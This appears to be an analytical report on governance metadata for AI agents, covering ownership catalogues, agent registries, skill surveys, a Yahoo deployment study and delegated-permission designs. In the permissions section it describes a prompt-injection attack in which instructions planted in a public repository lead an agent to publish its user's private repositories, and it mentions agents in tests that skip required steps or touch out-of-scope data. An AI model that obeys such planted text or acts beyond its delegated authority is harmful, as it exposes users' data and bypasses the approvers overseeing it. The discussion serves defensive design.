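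The release record for payments-api mixes the two designs. It takes the owner from the catalogue, but it names the "on-call payments engineer" as the approver and the payments team lead as the contact when the agent lacks permission. After the handover, the agent would report the result to billing but still ask payments for approval. The approval line should instead refer to the on-call engineer of whichever team owns the service.

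The agent should also read the owner from the entry's ownership relation rather than its owner field, as Backstage advises, because the catalogue may have taken the owner from somewhere else, such as a CODEOWNERS file (a list of who is responsible for which parts of the code). The catalogue is a cache of the files in the code repositories, so it can lag behind them. Backstage version 1.54.0 lets an agent queue a single entry for a fresh read. Backstage added this for agents that have just edited an entry, but a release agent could also use it before asking for approval.

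References can also fail because a company may reuse a deleted entry's name, so "payments-api" could later lead to a different service. Backstage gives each entry a unique ID, but the ID can change if someone removes a file and registers it again, and the documentation advises against using it outside Backstage.

A service's owner can change after an agent looks it up. An investigator who opens the catalogue in December will see the owner at that time, and may not realise that another team approved a release in May. The agent therefore has to log the owner it found and the time of the lookup.

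### Which data an API touches

A list of dependent services doesn't show the damage an agent can do to data. Suppose a customer-support agent calls the payments API to issue a refund. The API's definition lists inputs such as an order number and an amount, but it doesn't show that the call also writes to a ledger that the finance department uses for its monthly accounts. In Backstage, the agent could go from the API to the component that provides it, and from there to the payments database. But the link to the database covers the whole component, so the agent would get the same answer for a refund as for a request to read an exchange rate.

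In *Agent Fabric Context Catalog and the Future of AI Governance*, Sharma describes linking APIs to datasets accurately as the hardest problem in this field. Sharma writes for Salesforce, which sells a product for solving it, so the article is partly a sales pitch. But it usefully distinguishes links inferred by a tool from links an auditor can check.

According to Sharma, most governance tools infer which data an API uses by matching similar names, interpreting the API's documentation or comparing records from different systems. This yields "plausible mappings, not auditable ones". APIs on MuleSoft, Salesforce's integration platform, declare their data sources in their configuration, so the catalogue can read the link directly. For other APIs, Salesforce's product also has to infer the link. It labels each inferred link, gives it a confidence score and sends doubtful ones to a person to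 approve, reject or correct.

Sharma gives no figures for how often the guesses are right, or for how many of a typical company's APIs run outside MuleSoft. The configured links show only what an API can reach, so Salesforce adds an identifier to each request and follows it from system to system to find what a particular call reached. This trace exists only after the call, so it helps an investigator more than it helps an agent deciding whether to issue the refund. The agent should also be wary when it finds no link to confidential data, because the tool may have failed to guess one.

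### Registries of agents

The payments team also needs to know which agents can call its service and who runs them. An agent registry is a catalogue for looking this up. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry* lists agents, MCP servers, skills and endpoints. According to Google Cloud, it automatically adds agents that run on certain Google products. Someone has to manually register agents that run on the company's own servers or in another cloud, so any that are forgotten won't be listed.

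Google Cloud's *Key concepts* separates an agent's identifier, a permanent name that other software uses to find it, from the account under which it holds permissions. (Google calls this account the "agent principal", though in the payments case the principal in the usual sense is still the engineer.) The registry can also hold bindings, which connect an agent to the things it calls. A binding might connect the release agent to a deployment server, but that server may handle hundreds of services, so the payments team couldn't tell from the binding that the agent can change payments-api.

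For each agent, the registry automatically fills in the account, where the agent runs and the framework used to build it. It does not fill in an owner, but a company can record owners in App Hub. The registry handles versions of skills better than Backstage does. It keeps each revision as an immutable snapshot, and an administrator chooses which revision agents get by default.

Mistakes in a registry can affect security. Google's gateway for agent traffic checks the registry before it allows a connection, according to Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*. Google Cloud warns that if someone registers an endpoint with the setting meant for agents, the registry files it as an agent, and policies written for endpoints won't apply to it as expected.

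Google's registry serves one company at a time, whereas *AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a record that would accompany an agent from its supplier to its customers. The record has ten categories, ranging from the underlying model to legal compliance. Its permission fields specify what the agent may do, to which resources, until when, and which organisation granted the permission. In Grogan's example, a financial company uses an agent to prepare its regulatory reports. As the quarterly deadline approaches, the agent gains permission to write to the official reporting system, subject to mandatory human review. It loses that permission once the report is submitted.

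Outside specialists would sign the parts of the record they had checked. A security firm, for example, might vouch for the agent's security controls. A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but the statement may still be wrong. Grogan's use of expiry times could be more helpful to a company that only wants to keep its own records accurate. Each group of facts expires after a set period, perhaps minutes for performance figures and months for certificates. Backstage's owner field has no expiry time. If it did, someone would have to confirm regularly that the billing team still runs payments-api.

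AgentFacts describes the agent but not the services it acts on. It also has no field for the person or team responsible for the agent, a strange omission from a standard meant for governance. Grogan reports no deployments, so we don't yet know whether suppliers would fill in such a long form or customers would trust the signatures. Project NANDA's "Verified AgentFacts" is a separate proposal, described in *Beyond DNS* (2025), which is mainly about how agents on the open internet could find and authenticate one another.

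Several other registries also aim mainly at discovery. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches and describes only one, Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, as a managed directory for enterprises. The others mostly help software find agents and tools and learn what they can do. That helps a developer choose a tool, but the payments team still wouldn't know whom to call when an unfamiliar agent starts changing the team's service.

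### How accurate are real catalogues?

There are few good figures on how accurate ownership records are. When a catalogue makes the owner field compulsory, a company can report that all its registered services have an owner, but this shows only that somebody filled in the field. The team named there may have disbanded, and the figure leaves out services that nobody registered. A proper audit would sample running services and ask the supposed owners whether the entries were right.

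Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company Sola Security, came closest to such an audit in *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*. They studied cloud resources such as databases and load balancers, not entries in a service catalogue. In the one organisation they examined, nobody used the standard owner and team tags. They also cite a vendor's survey of 300 security and IT professionals, about half of whom reported spending at least as much time coordinating repairs, including finding owners, as analysing risks.

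Gilat and colleagues built a system of AI agents that works out owners from records of people's work, such as tickets, code changes and audit logs. Given a load balancer named "payments-api-prod-alb", for instance, an agent would infer that it belongs to the payments API in production and search for tickets and code that mention it. If an automated pipeline created the resource, the agent looks for the person whose code change or ticket triggered the pipeline.

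They compared the system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 100 resources. Claude Code could read the same organisation's live systems but had no prior knowledge of its habits. No list of correct owners existed, so they pooled the names that the two systems proposed and checked the evidence for each against the records. With people weighted by how closely they were connected to a resource, the new system found 92.1% of the verified owners, compared with 54.8% for Claude Code. Its precision, the share of its proposed owners that were correct, was 86.6%, compared with 77.4% for Claude Code.

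These results suggest that an agent can recover much of the ownership information that people never wrote down, provided that it first learns where a particular organisation leaves evidence of ownership. But an owner whom both systems missed would not be in the pool, so the true share of owners found could be lower than 92.1%. The test also covered only one organisation, and the company that ran the test works on this kind of product.

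The definition of an owner matters even more for the payments release. Gilat and colleagues give an engineer who builds or changes a resource the same weight as its named owner. This makes sense for a security alert, which should reach someone who can fix the problem, but it would be a poor way to choose an approver. An engineer who changed payments-api last month may have no authority to approve version 2.3.1.

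## How common is governance metadata, and does it help?

None of the large surveys of context files and skills counts how many name a service's owner, limit what an agent may do or require someone's approval. They count related things, such as security advice and optional fields, and those counts suggest that governance metadata is rare. There is even less evidence on whether it helps. The fullest account comes from Yahoo, where engineers thought well of the company's skills, but most of the "metadata" in those skills was there to help the agent find them.

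### Security advice in context files

Bakal writes that only 14.5% of context files specify security and governance constraints, and that the vast majority of knowledge artefacts now given to agents "carry no governance metadata whatsoever". The 14.5% figure comes from *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,303 context files from 1,925 open-source repositories. Its current version reports security instructions in 14.8% of files and instructions about the software's performance in 14.5%.

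These percentages come from a random sample of 332 of the 2,303 files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues used programs to measure the length and edit history of the full set, but people had to read files to classify their contents. Two readers labelled each file in the sample independently, and a third settled their disagreements. In the sample, 14.8% is about 49 files and 14.5% is about 48. Chance alone could move either figure by about four percentage points, so it hardly matters which one Bakal quotes.

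The survey didn't measure governance. Its 16 categories include testing, architecture and security, but there is none for ownership, permissions or approval. The security category covers vulnerabilities, good practice and other considerations for the security of the software. In the survey's example, a project called Hypha documents which users can reach which of its services. This helps an agent write code that respects Hypha's access rules, but it doesn't cover whether the agent may deploy Hypha or who would have to approve the deployment.

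Some permission rules were probably counted under other categories. A rule such as "never merge a change without a review" would fit under development process, which the readers found in 65.1% of files, or under the agent's role and behaviour, which they found in 24.1%. The share of files with some limit on the agent could therefore be well above 14.8%, and the share that name an owner could be close to zero, but neither can be determined from the survey.

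The survey found that developers write most often about testing (75.9% of files), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). All of the files came from public repositories, and a small open-source project may have no service tiers or on-call rota to record. Companies' private files might contain more of this information, so Bakal's claim about the vast majority of knowledge artefacts is broader than the survey supports.

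### Optional fields in skills

Metadata is easier to count in skills because a program can check whether a field is present. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) compared skills from the public registry skills.sh with skills that developers kept alongside their own projects. It analysed 13,206 registry skills and 16,244 project skills concerned with software engineering. Nearly all had the compulsory name and description, but few had any of the optional fields.

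| Optional field | Registry skills | Project skills |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 16.06% | 9.08% |
| Allowed tools | 14.95% | 12.47% |
| Metadata | 13.08% | 10.37% |
| Compatibility | 3.98% | 3.18% |

The metadata row is the most useful because any owner or service name would be in that field. At most about one skill in eight could have an owner listed there, and the true share is probably much lower, since the field might contain only an author's name or a version number. An author could also put "owner" on its own line at the top of the file, but *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of skills for researchers, notes that the specification treats any label outside the six standard ones as an error.

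The allowed-tools field is the closest to a permission, though it is much less specific than Bakal's permission scope. It can approve a deployment tool in advance, but it doesn't limit the tool to payments-api or to staging.

Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger collection of public skills. Only 11.25% had a licence and 20.12% a version number. They conclude that skills have enough metadata for an agent to activate them but "far too little" for anyone to govern their provenance.

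Skills often state governance rules in their main text instead of in metadata fields. Gao and colleagues closely read 180 skills, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering. They found prohibitions or other constraints in 45% of these skills and instructions for dealing with the user in 63%. Those instructions often told the agent to get the user's consent before an important step. One project-management skill, for example, has an approval rule that requires confirmation before the agent merges code or deletes a branch. The sample gave rare subjects the same weight as common ones, so these percentages don't apply to skills in general.

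Authorship details can also disappear when developers copy a skill. Gao and colleagues examined 188 skills that developers altered when adopting them from the registry. In 33, the changes affected details of where the skill came from or how it was distributed, and adopters often removed the licence and the author's name. This may be harmless in a personal project, but in a company it could leave an agent with a procedure that nobody is responsible for.

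As with owners in a service catalogue, a completed field may not mean much. *After the Party* (2026), a study of another public registry, points out that the owner, version and review-status fields on a skill's page do not show that a person has inspected the skill.

### The 26.1% of skills with a possible vulnerability

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed skills for dangerous content instead of missing fields. It scanned 31,132 of the skills collected from two public marketplaces in December 2025 and flagged 26.1% for at least one vulnerability. The most common kinds were ways to send private data elsewhere (13.3% of skills) and ways to gain more access than the skill's purpose required (11.8%).

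Their scanner first searched for suspicious patterns, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. A language model then read each suspicious skill in full and judged whether the pattern was harmful in context. To check the results, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 with a vulnerability. The scanner flagged 60 of the 200, and 52 of those were correct, a precision of 86.7%. It missed the other 11 vulnerable skills, so its recall, the share of real cases it found, was 82.5%. After allowing for such errors and for variation in the language model's answers, Liu and colleagues estimate that 23% to 30% of skills are vulnerable.

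Only 5.2% of skills had patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent, far fewer than the quarter counted as vulnerable. Liu and colleagues warn that their method can't reliably distinguish an attack from careless code, or from a risky pattern that might never cause harm. A skill could count as vulnerable because it didn't specify an exact version of a software package it used. Security testing tools also look dangerous because of the work they do, and excluding them lowers the vulnerable share to 24.8%. The data also come from the first few months of a new format, before marketplaces had done much vetting.

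The survey didn't test whether governance metadata would have prevented any of these problems. A permission scope might stop a flagged skill from reading passwords if some program enforced the scope, but an owner field wouldn't. Skills with scripts had about twice the odds of a vulnerability as skills with only instructions. This is awkward for Bakal's design, because validators are scripts too and someone has to review them.

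### Yahoo's 87 skills

Bakal led the most detailed deployment of AKUs so far, at Yahoo, which has about 2,000 engineers. The company's rules for cloud accounts, security and deployment were spread across wikis, runbooks and code repositories. Without them, a general-purpose AI assistant gave generic advice that engineers had to correct. Bakal's team rewrote the rules as 87 skills, 79 for the whole company and eight for particular teams. The skills covered tasks such as setting up a new engineer's computer, deploying services, responding to incidents and securing cloud resources.

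Once an engineer had installed the plugin, the assistant chose which skills to use. If the engineer asked how to deploy a service or pasted in an error message, the assistant loaded whichever skills matched. Each skill could lead to others, for example from logging in to creating a project, deploying the service and securing it.

The team surveyed engineers in the first half of May 2026. Of the 67 who responded, 40 were active users, 19 had never installed the plugin and eight had stopped using it. The active users gave mostly favourable answers:

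| What the survey asked | Result among active users |
|---|---|
| Does it reduce the effort of remembering Yahoo's conventions? | 75% agreed |
| Does it answer quickly enough to keep working? | 72% agreed |
| Does it often bring up requirements they hadn't thought to ask about? | 67% agreed |
| Does it help them follow required policies at the first try? | 66% agreed |
| How much time does it save? | 2.6 hours a week on average |
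| Is the assistant better with the plugin than without it? | 60% said noticeably or dramatically better |
| What if someone turned it off? | 64% would miss it; 36% wouldn't notice or would adjust |

The result closest to governance is the 66% of users who agreed that the plugin helps them comply. This is not the share of tasks that complied, and nobody counted policy violations before and after the engineers installed the plugin. Bakal says the answers measure perceived experience, but the paper's summary still lists "higher rates of first-try compliance" among the effects.

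The average time saved also depends heavily on a few people. About 8% of active users, which would be three of the 40, reported saving ten hours or more a week, and those three would account for over a quarter of the hours reported. Bakal gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 3.6 hours for the average, and extrapolates from the average to about 29,000 hours a year across all 238 active installations. But Bakal recommends citing only the per-engineer figure, because nobody knows whether the other users save as much as those who answered.

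### How far the survey can be trusted

Yahoo had no control group of similar engineers who used the same assistant without the plugin over the same weeks. This is a serious problem because half of the active users received a more capable AI model during the survey period, and about a third had recently started on an unfamiliar codebase. A better model could easily make engineers feel that the whole assistant, including the plugin, had improved.

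Bakal argues that the effects are too large for either change to explain alone, but the statistics don't support this. Bakal compared the average answer with "neutral", the middle of a five-point scale, and reported the gap as an effect size. This gap measures how strongly people agreed with favourable statements about the plugin. Because there is nothing to compare their answers with, we can't tell from it how much the plugin changed their work. The gap would be just as large if the new model had made everyone happier with their tools.

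The question about the assistant with and without the plugin comes closer to a controlled comparison. Users compared the assistant with the plugin to the same assistant connected to Yahoo's other knowledge tools, including its internal search. But they did so from memory, and their average answer was 3.57, where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant dramatically better.

The people who answered may not have been typical either. The survey was voluntary and went out through the plugin's community channels. Of the 40 active users, 21 worked in the business unit that maintained the skills. Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the other 19, which is mildly reassuring, but the survey could have missed a real difference between groups this small. The team that built the plugin also wrote the questions. Bakal acknowledges these problems and calls the study an "existence proof", which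 seems right. It shows that a large company can write such skills, and that the engineers who use them mostly like them.

### What "metadata" meant at Yahoo

Even a perfect survey of this plugin would provide little information about ownership or permission fields. Bakal reports that each skill had the components of an AKU, but several of those components had a narrower meaning in practice than in the design.

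| Component | In Bakal's design | At Yahoo |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational metadata | Owner, service tier, on-call contact, environment and so on | Keywords and error messages that help the assistant find the skill |
| Governance constraints | Permission scope, approval, audit and compliance tags | Citations of Yahoo's official sources, and the policy constraints in the procedure |
| Activation policy | Rules on which agents may use which skills, and when | Matching the engineer's question to a skill |
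| Validators | Scripts that check the agent's work | Checks after an action, for some skills |

The activation policy changed the most. In Bakal's design, it could prevent an agent from using a skill in production or during an incident. At Yahoo, it was a way of finding the right skill. Both versions determine which skills an agent loads, but only Bakal's limits which ones the agent is allowed to use.

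Search terms are still useful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, found that 52.3% of 138,133 public skills didn't explain when an agent should use them. In their test of a simple keyword search on a sample of 20,000, the search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was well formed and 82.6% when the description had a defect. A language model might choose better than a keyword search, so the gap could be different in practice. Yahoo's engineers may have benefited from good search terms without any help from an owner field.

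The policy constraints are a more likely reason engineers felt that the plugin helped them comply. A Yahoo skill that creates a cloud resource must lead to another skill that applies the company's security rules to that resource. Before accepting a change to a skill, reviewers checked for this link and checked that the procedure and its citations were accurate. An engineer who asked for a new database would therefore get the security steps without having to know about them. This is a form of governance, and it probably deserves more credit than Bakal's broader claims about metadata. But it works by including the right steps, and we can't tell from the survey whether an approval field or a named owner would have added anything.

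Validator coverage was also uneven across the 87 skills. Bakal gives no count, but says many skills relied on review before publication and on links to security skills. Some procedures were interactive or had results that a script couldn't easily check. Validator coverage is supposed to determine how far a skill can run without a person, so Yahoo tested that part of the design on only some skills. Some users also received outdated or conflicting skills, which would have weakened any benefit.

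### Controlled tests of skills

A better way to measure a skill's effect is to give an agent the same task with and without the skill. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, did this with skills in use at the company. Across 947 pairs of runs covering 58 skills, the skills raised the average score for accuracy and for reaching the goal by 0.18, on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. The model, workspace and scoring stayed the same within each pair, so a model upgrade couldn't explain the gain.

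SkillsBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues cite, found that human-curated skills raised task completion by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the models wrote for themselves brought no measurable benefit. This suggests that a good skill helps an agent, but these tests add or remove the whole skill, so they don't show how much of the help comes from the governance fields. Liu's *Contractual Skills* experiment came closer to testing this, but it compared ways of arranging similar information and found only tiny differences.

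### Controlled tests of context files

The results for context files are less encouraging. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 real programming tasks from popular projects without context files, and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file and with one that a language model had written. On the 138 tasks, it also tried the developers' file. An attempt succeeded if the finished code passed a set of tests.

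Files written by developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Files written by language models lowered it slightly, which could also be due to chance. Bakal cites this study as evidence that both kinds of file reduce success, but the study's current version doesn't support that.

The effect on cost was clearer. Files written by language models raised the cost of a task by 20% on the popular projects and 23% on the others. For the developers' files, Gloaguen and colleagues give an increase of "at most 19%", but 19% appears to be the average across the four agents in their cost table. For one agent, the cost of a task rose from 38 to 54 cents. The agents ran more tests and read more of the code, partly because they were following the files' instructions. When a file mentioned a particular package manager, agents used it 1.6 times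 per task on average, and almost never otherwise.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Each agent tried every task three times with no context file, three times with the full file, and three times with a set of reference pages it could consult.

| Agent | No context | Full context file | Reference pages |
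|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% passed | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% passed | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri calculates that it would have detected even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. Khatri also examined failed attempts that came close to passing and found mostly engineering mistakes. A context file would not have supplied the skill needed to avoid them. For example, one agent wrote a whole optimisation step correctly except for a subtle bug.

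One file did contain a fact that was hard to guess: the project's full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run. With that warning, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% sooner. This could be chance, since there were only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar gain. Still, it suggests that context is most likely to help when it covers things an agent can't learn from the code, such as how long the tests take or which team has to approve a release, rather than the project's structure, which it can. An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri discusses, also found that context files made agents faster and led them to produce less text.

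These experiments measured whether an agent's code worked, so none of them tested the main reason for having governance metadata. The on-call engineer's name won't help an agent fix a rounding error in payments-api, but it becomes useful when the agent is about to release the fix. A context file that doesn't improve the code may or may not prevent an unauthorised release. The cost results do apply to governance metadata, because every line an agent reads adds to the cost, even if the task doesn't need it. That is a good reason to keep approval rules in the release skill, so that the agent reads them only when it is releasing something.

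### Testing how an agent did the job

A test of whether governance metadata helps has to examine the steps an agent took as well as the result. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports 240 runs of business tasks with three models, in which the researchers checked which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs. The agent got all the final numbers right in 175 runs, but in 162 of those it departed from the expected process in at least one way, for example by skipping a stage or using data outside the task's scope.

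Some of those departures may have been harmless, such as an extra tool call, but a test that checked only the final numbers would have given all 175 runs full marks. Similarly, version 2.3.1 of a release could be running perfectly in production although nobody approved it. Checking that the agent has read the rule is not enough either. In a customer-support test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a multi-agent system retrieved the current policy every time but passed only 40% of the trials.

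*CAGE-1* proposes a broader test for cases where an agent's sources disagree or someone's authority changes. An evaluator scores the agent on twelve aspects, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and how it handles failures. Each score runs from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored and backed by evidence). A rule that is written down but not consistently automated scores 2. To score 3, the rule must be technically enforced at the time of the action. A company could therefore fill in every field of an AKU and still score 2 for policy enforcement.

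In one of its examples, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may create payment requests, but company policy requires further approval above $50,000. The agent's memory also includes an earlier payment to this supplier, which might lead it to treat the new one as routine. To pass, the agent has to prepare the payment without sending it, pass the request to an approver, and record which rule stopped it. The evaluator then adds the approval and repeats the request, and the payment should go through. The repeat is useful because an agent that refused every payment would pass the first half of the test.

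In another example, an HR agent finds an outdated leave policy, and its memory contains an exception once granted to a different employee. The agent should follow the current policy and refer any new exception to a person. In a further example, an IT agent has to check its authority, the change window and the possible damage before restarting part of a production system.

*CAGE-1* reports no experimental results. It gives before-and-after scores for the finance agent, with a column headed "observed difference", but describes all its cases as illustrative scenarios. It suggests trying the method on three to five agents with different levels of risk, and introducing faults such as a missing approval or an outdated document. Until someone does this, there is no evidence that a high score predicts safer behaviour, or that two evaluators would give an agent the same score.

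A company could adapt the method to test the fields themselves by running the payments release many times in a test environment, with the full record in some runs and the owner, the tier or the approval rule removed in others. It could also transfer the service to the billing team halfway through a run. Counting how often the agent asked the wrong person, or released without approval, would show what each field contributes. Neither the Yahoo survey nor the experiments with context files measured this.

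## Whose permissions does an agent use?

An agent gets access from the credential it presents, not from a metadata field that names an owner or approver. When an agent releases version 2.3.1 of payments-api, the deployment system accepts the command because it comes with a valid credential. That credential could be the engineer's, the agent's own, or one that records that the agent is acting for the engineer. The choice affects how much the agent can access and what an investigator can later learn from the logs.

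*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "authority" for everything a principal may access or cause to happen, and "permission" for one specific operation that a policy allows. A "grant" passes part of a user's authority to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. Most of the payments team engineer's authority has nothing to do with version 2.3.1, so the grant for this release should be small.

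### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest way to give the agent access is to let it use an engineer's login. Nobody has to create an account or decide what the agent may do, because it can do whatever the engineer can. But the deployment log then contains only the engineer's name, so if a faulty version goes out, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent issued the command.

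*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how much more access an agent can have than it needs, using the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

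In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described an attack that used these excess permissions. An attacker plants instructions in a public repository. An agent reads them while doing ordinary work, then opens its user's private repositories and publishes what it finds. This was a demonstration, so it shows what the permissions made possible, not how often such thefts happen. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented it. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and people who have to keep issuing new tokens will be tempted to issue one broad token and forget about it.

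A company can instead give the agent its own identity, with its own account and permissions. The log then names the agent, and an administrator can disable it without locking the engineer out. Microsoft's security guidance, which Parkinson and colleagues cite, recommends a dedicated identity with a specific scope for each agent. But one release agent may serve fifty engineers in ten teams, so its account has to cover every service that any of them might release. The log also shows only that the release agent changed payments-api, not who asked it to.

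Recorded delegation fills that gap. The agent keeps its own identity, and each request carries a record of the principal, the task and the conditions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes a formal version in which agents never impersonate users and can act only with a user's delegation, so even a nightly job would need a user to delegate it.

| Arrangement | What limits the agent | What the log can show |
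|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The engineer's permissions | The engineer, with no sign of the agent |
| Own identity | The agent's permissions | The agent, but not who asked |
| Recorded delegation | The engineer's permissions and the terms of the delegation | Both of them, the task and the terms |

A recorded delegation can still be broad. An engineer could delegate all their permissions to an agent, without conditions or an end date, which Ibrahim and Li consider equivalent to impersonation. The log would be better than if the agent had used the engineer's login, but the agent could do just as much damage.

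### The confused deputy

An agent with its own broad permissions is vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988. The deputy is a program with more authority than the people it serves. The problem occurs when someone leads it to use that authority to do something they couldn't do themselves.

Suppose a contractor on another project, who has no right to release payments-api, asks the release agent to release it. The deployment system checks only the agent's credential, which is genuine and covers payments-api, so the release goes ahead. Authentication has worked correctly, and the log shows an authorised agent doing the kind of job it was built for.

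A request can also come from text that an agent reads. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in such text, as a variant of the confused deputy. In the GitHub attack, a stranger with no access to the private repositories used the user's access by leaving a message for the agent. A mailbox carries the same risk, since an agent needs permission to read it and anyone can send a message to it.

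Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from authority to make one. An agent can use a trusted staff directory to find the payments team lead's address. But a wiki page that reads "all releases are pre-approved this week" doesn't count as approval, even if the agent finds it in a normal search, unless the company has given the page's author the power to approve releases.

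The usual defence is to check both the requester's authority and the agent's on each tool call. Surapani and colleagues list the facts needed to decide whether to allow a call, shown here with the payments release as an example: the chain of principals (the engineer and the agent), the operation (release), its target and inputs (payments-api in production, version 2.3.1), the scope of the delegation (this one task), the time and session (Tuesday at 14:00), and the source of the information behind the call (the engineer's message). Storing these facts with the decision also gives investigators a good audit record.

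### Delegated authority may only shrink

The engineer can't give the agent permission to release refunds-api if the engineer doesn't have it. The agent might ask a second agent to watch the error rate, and could pass on its permission to read metrics without also passing on its permission to release. Security engineers call this narrowing of permissions "attenuation". No recipient can get more permissions than the giver has, so even a long chain of agents can't gain a permission that nobody at the start had.

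Ibrahim and Li describe several ways to limit a delegation. It can cover only some actions or resources, apply only on the company network, expire at a set time, or require approval from several people. It can also limit onward delegation. A depth of 0 means the agent can't pass its authority to another agent, and a depth of 1 allows one further step. In their example, a user named Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent has an active session in the engineering department's scope. The agent can open a folder in that scope because Bob can. When the hour ends, or someone removes the session, the agent loses access without anyone editing the folder's own rules.

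It can be hard to decide whether one permission is smaller than another. Permission to release to staging is clearly smaller than permission to release to any environment, but permission to read every customer's payment history is neither larger nor smaller than permission to change one customer's address. Ibrahim and Li leave this ordering to each organisation, which is reasonable, but a company then has a fair amount of work to do before software can apply the rule. Zhou and Zhang describe credentials that use cryptography to stop a holder from widening their scope. These credentials enforce whatever scope the first issuer wrote, even if it was too broad.

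An agent can gain authority during a task, but only if someone entitled to grant it does so, such as an on-call engineer who approves an extra step. It can also lose authority before the task ends. Zhou and Zhang warn that a second agent may carry on after the first has changed its plan, and that a saved copy of a document can remain after the right to read the original has ended. If the engineer leaves the payments team five minutes into the canary release, the company needs a rule for whether the agent finishes, rolls back or stops. No option is clearly right, though stopping halfway may be the worst.

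### The payments release as an intersection

For the payments release, the agent should be able to do only what four sets of permissions all allow. The engineer's permissions come from roles and team membership, the agent's from its registration record, and the skill's from its permission scope. The task's permissions are an estimate of what this request needs. The values below are invented, and every item concerns production unless it mentions staging.

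```
metrics    read error rates for payments-api
release    release version 2.3.1 of payments-api
other      release any other version of payments-api
rollback   restore the old version of payments-api
staging    release payments-api to staging
refunds    release refunds-api
records    read customers' payment records

engineer = {metrics, release, other, rollback, staging, records}
agent    = {metrics, release, other, rollback, staging, refunds}
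skill    = {metrics, release, other, rollback}
task     = {metrics, release, rollback, refunds}

engineer and agent      = {metrics, release, other, rollback, staging}
... and skill           = {metrics, release, other, rollback}
... and task            = {metrics, release, rollback}
```

The engineer can read customers' payment records, but the agent can't, because a release agent doesn't need them. It can't release to staging because this skill is only for production. It can't choose a different version because the engineer asked for 2.3.1. The estimate of the task wrongly included refunds-api, perhaps because refunds often breaks when payments changes. This does no harm because neither the engineer nor the skill has that permission.

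If the contractor makes the same request, the first set might be only {metrics, staging}. The intersection is then {metrics}, so the agent can report the error rate but not release anything. The agent's own permissions haven't changed, but the contractor can use only the ones they also have.

An intersection of permissions can also be too small. If the estimate of what the task needs left out "rollback" because the engineer's message didn't mention it, the agent could release a faulty version to customers and then lack permission to remove it. The task's permission set has to include what the agent will need if the release fails.

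Two published designs use similar rules, though neither matches the four sets exactly. Ibrahim and Li's design lets an agent access a resource only if three conditions hold. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) combines a limit for each department with a prediction of what the task needs.

| Set | Ibrahim and Li | Noyan |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | A user with access to the resource has delegated to the agent | The department's maximum permissions |
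| Agent | The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource | No separate set |
| Skill | No separate set | No separate set |
| Task | The resource falls within the delegation | A model's prediction from the request |

Noyan's design also removes some combinations of permissions that are dangerous together, which an intersection can't do, since it considers each permission separately.

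Ibrahim and Li's printed rule for opening a folder appears to have a gap. An agent passes if it has a session in the right scope and any user who can view the folder has delegated to it. The session identifies the agent but not the user it is working for. If one release agent serves both the payments engineer and the contractor, with sessions in the same scope, the engineer's delegation could let it open the folder while it works for the contractor. This is the confused deputy problem again. A company could avoid it by giving the agent a separate identity for each user, or by including the current user's permissions in every check, as the four sets do.

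### What the standards cover

Few of these ideas are in a finished standard. MCP bases its authorisation on OAuth 2.1, part of a family of standards that let a person give one program access to another without sharing a password. The person consents, and an authorisation server issues a token with an expiry time and a list of scopes, which are categories of permitted action. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents from different suppliers use to communicate, also has rules for authentication and scopes. Zhou and Zhang judge that both protocols standardise how the two ends of a connection identify themselves, but that their scopes are coarse. A typical scope might permit deployment without restricting the agent to deploying version 2.3.1 of payments-api once, before 16:00.

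Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it, and that a chain of agents needs nested tokens. They are promoting an alternative, so they have a reason to stress OAuth's weaknesses, but they acknowledge that the system receiving the token still makes the access decision. A deployment system could therefore accept an OAuth token and then check whether the engineer is still on the payments team.

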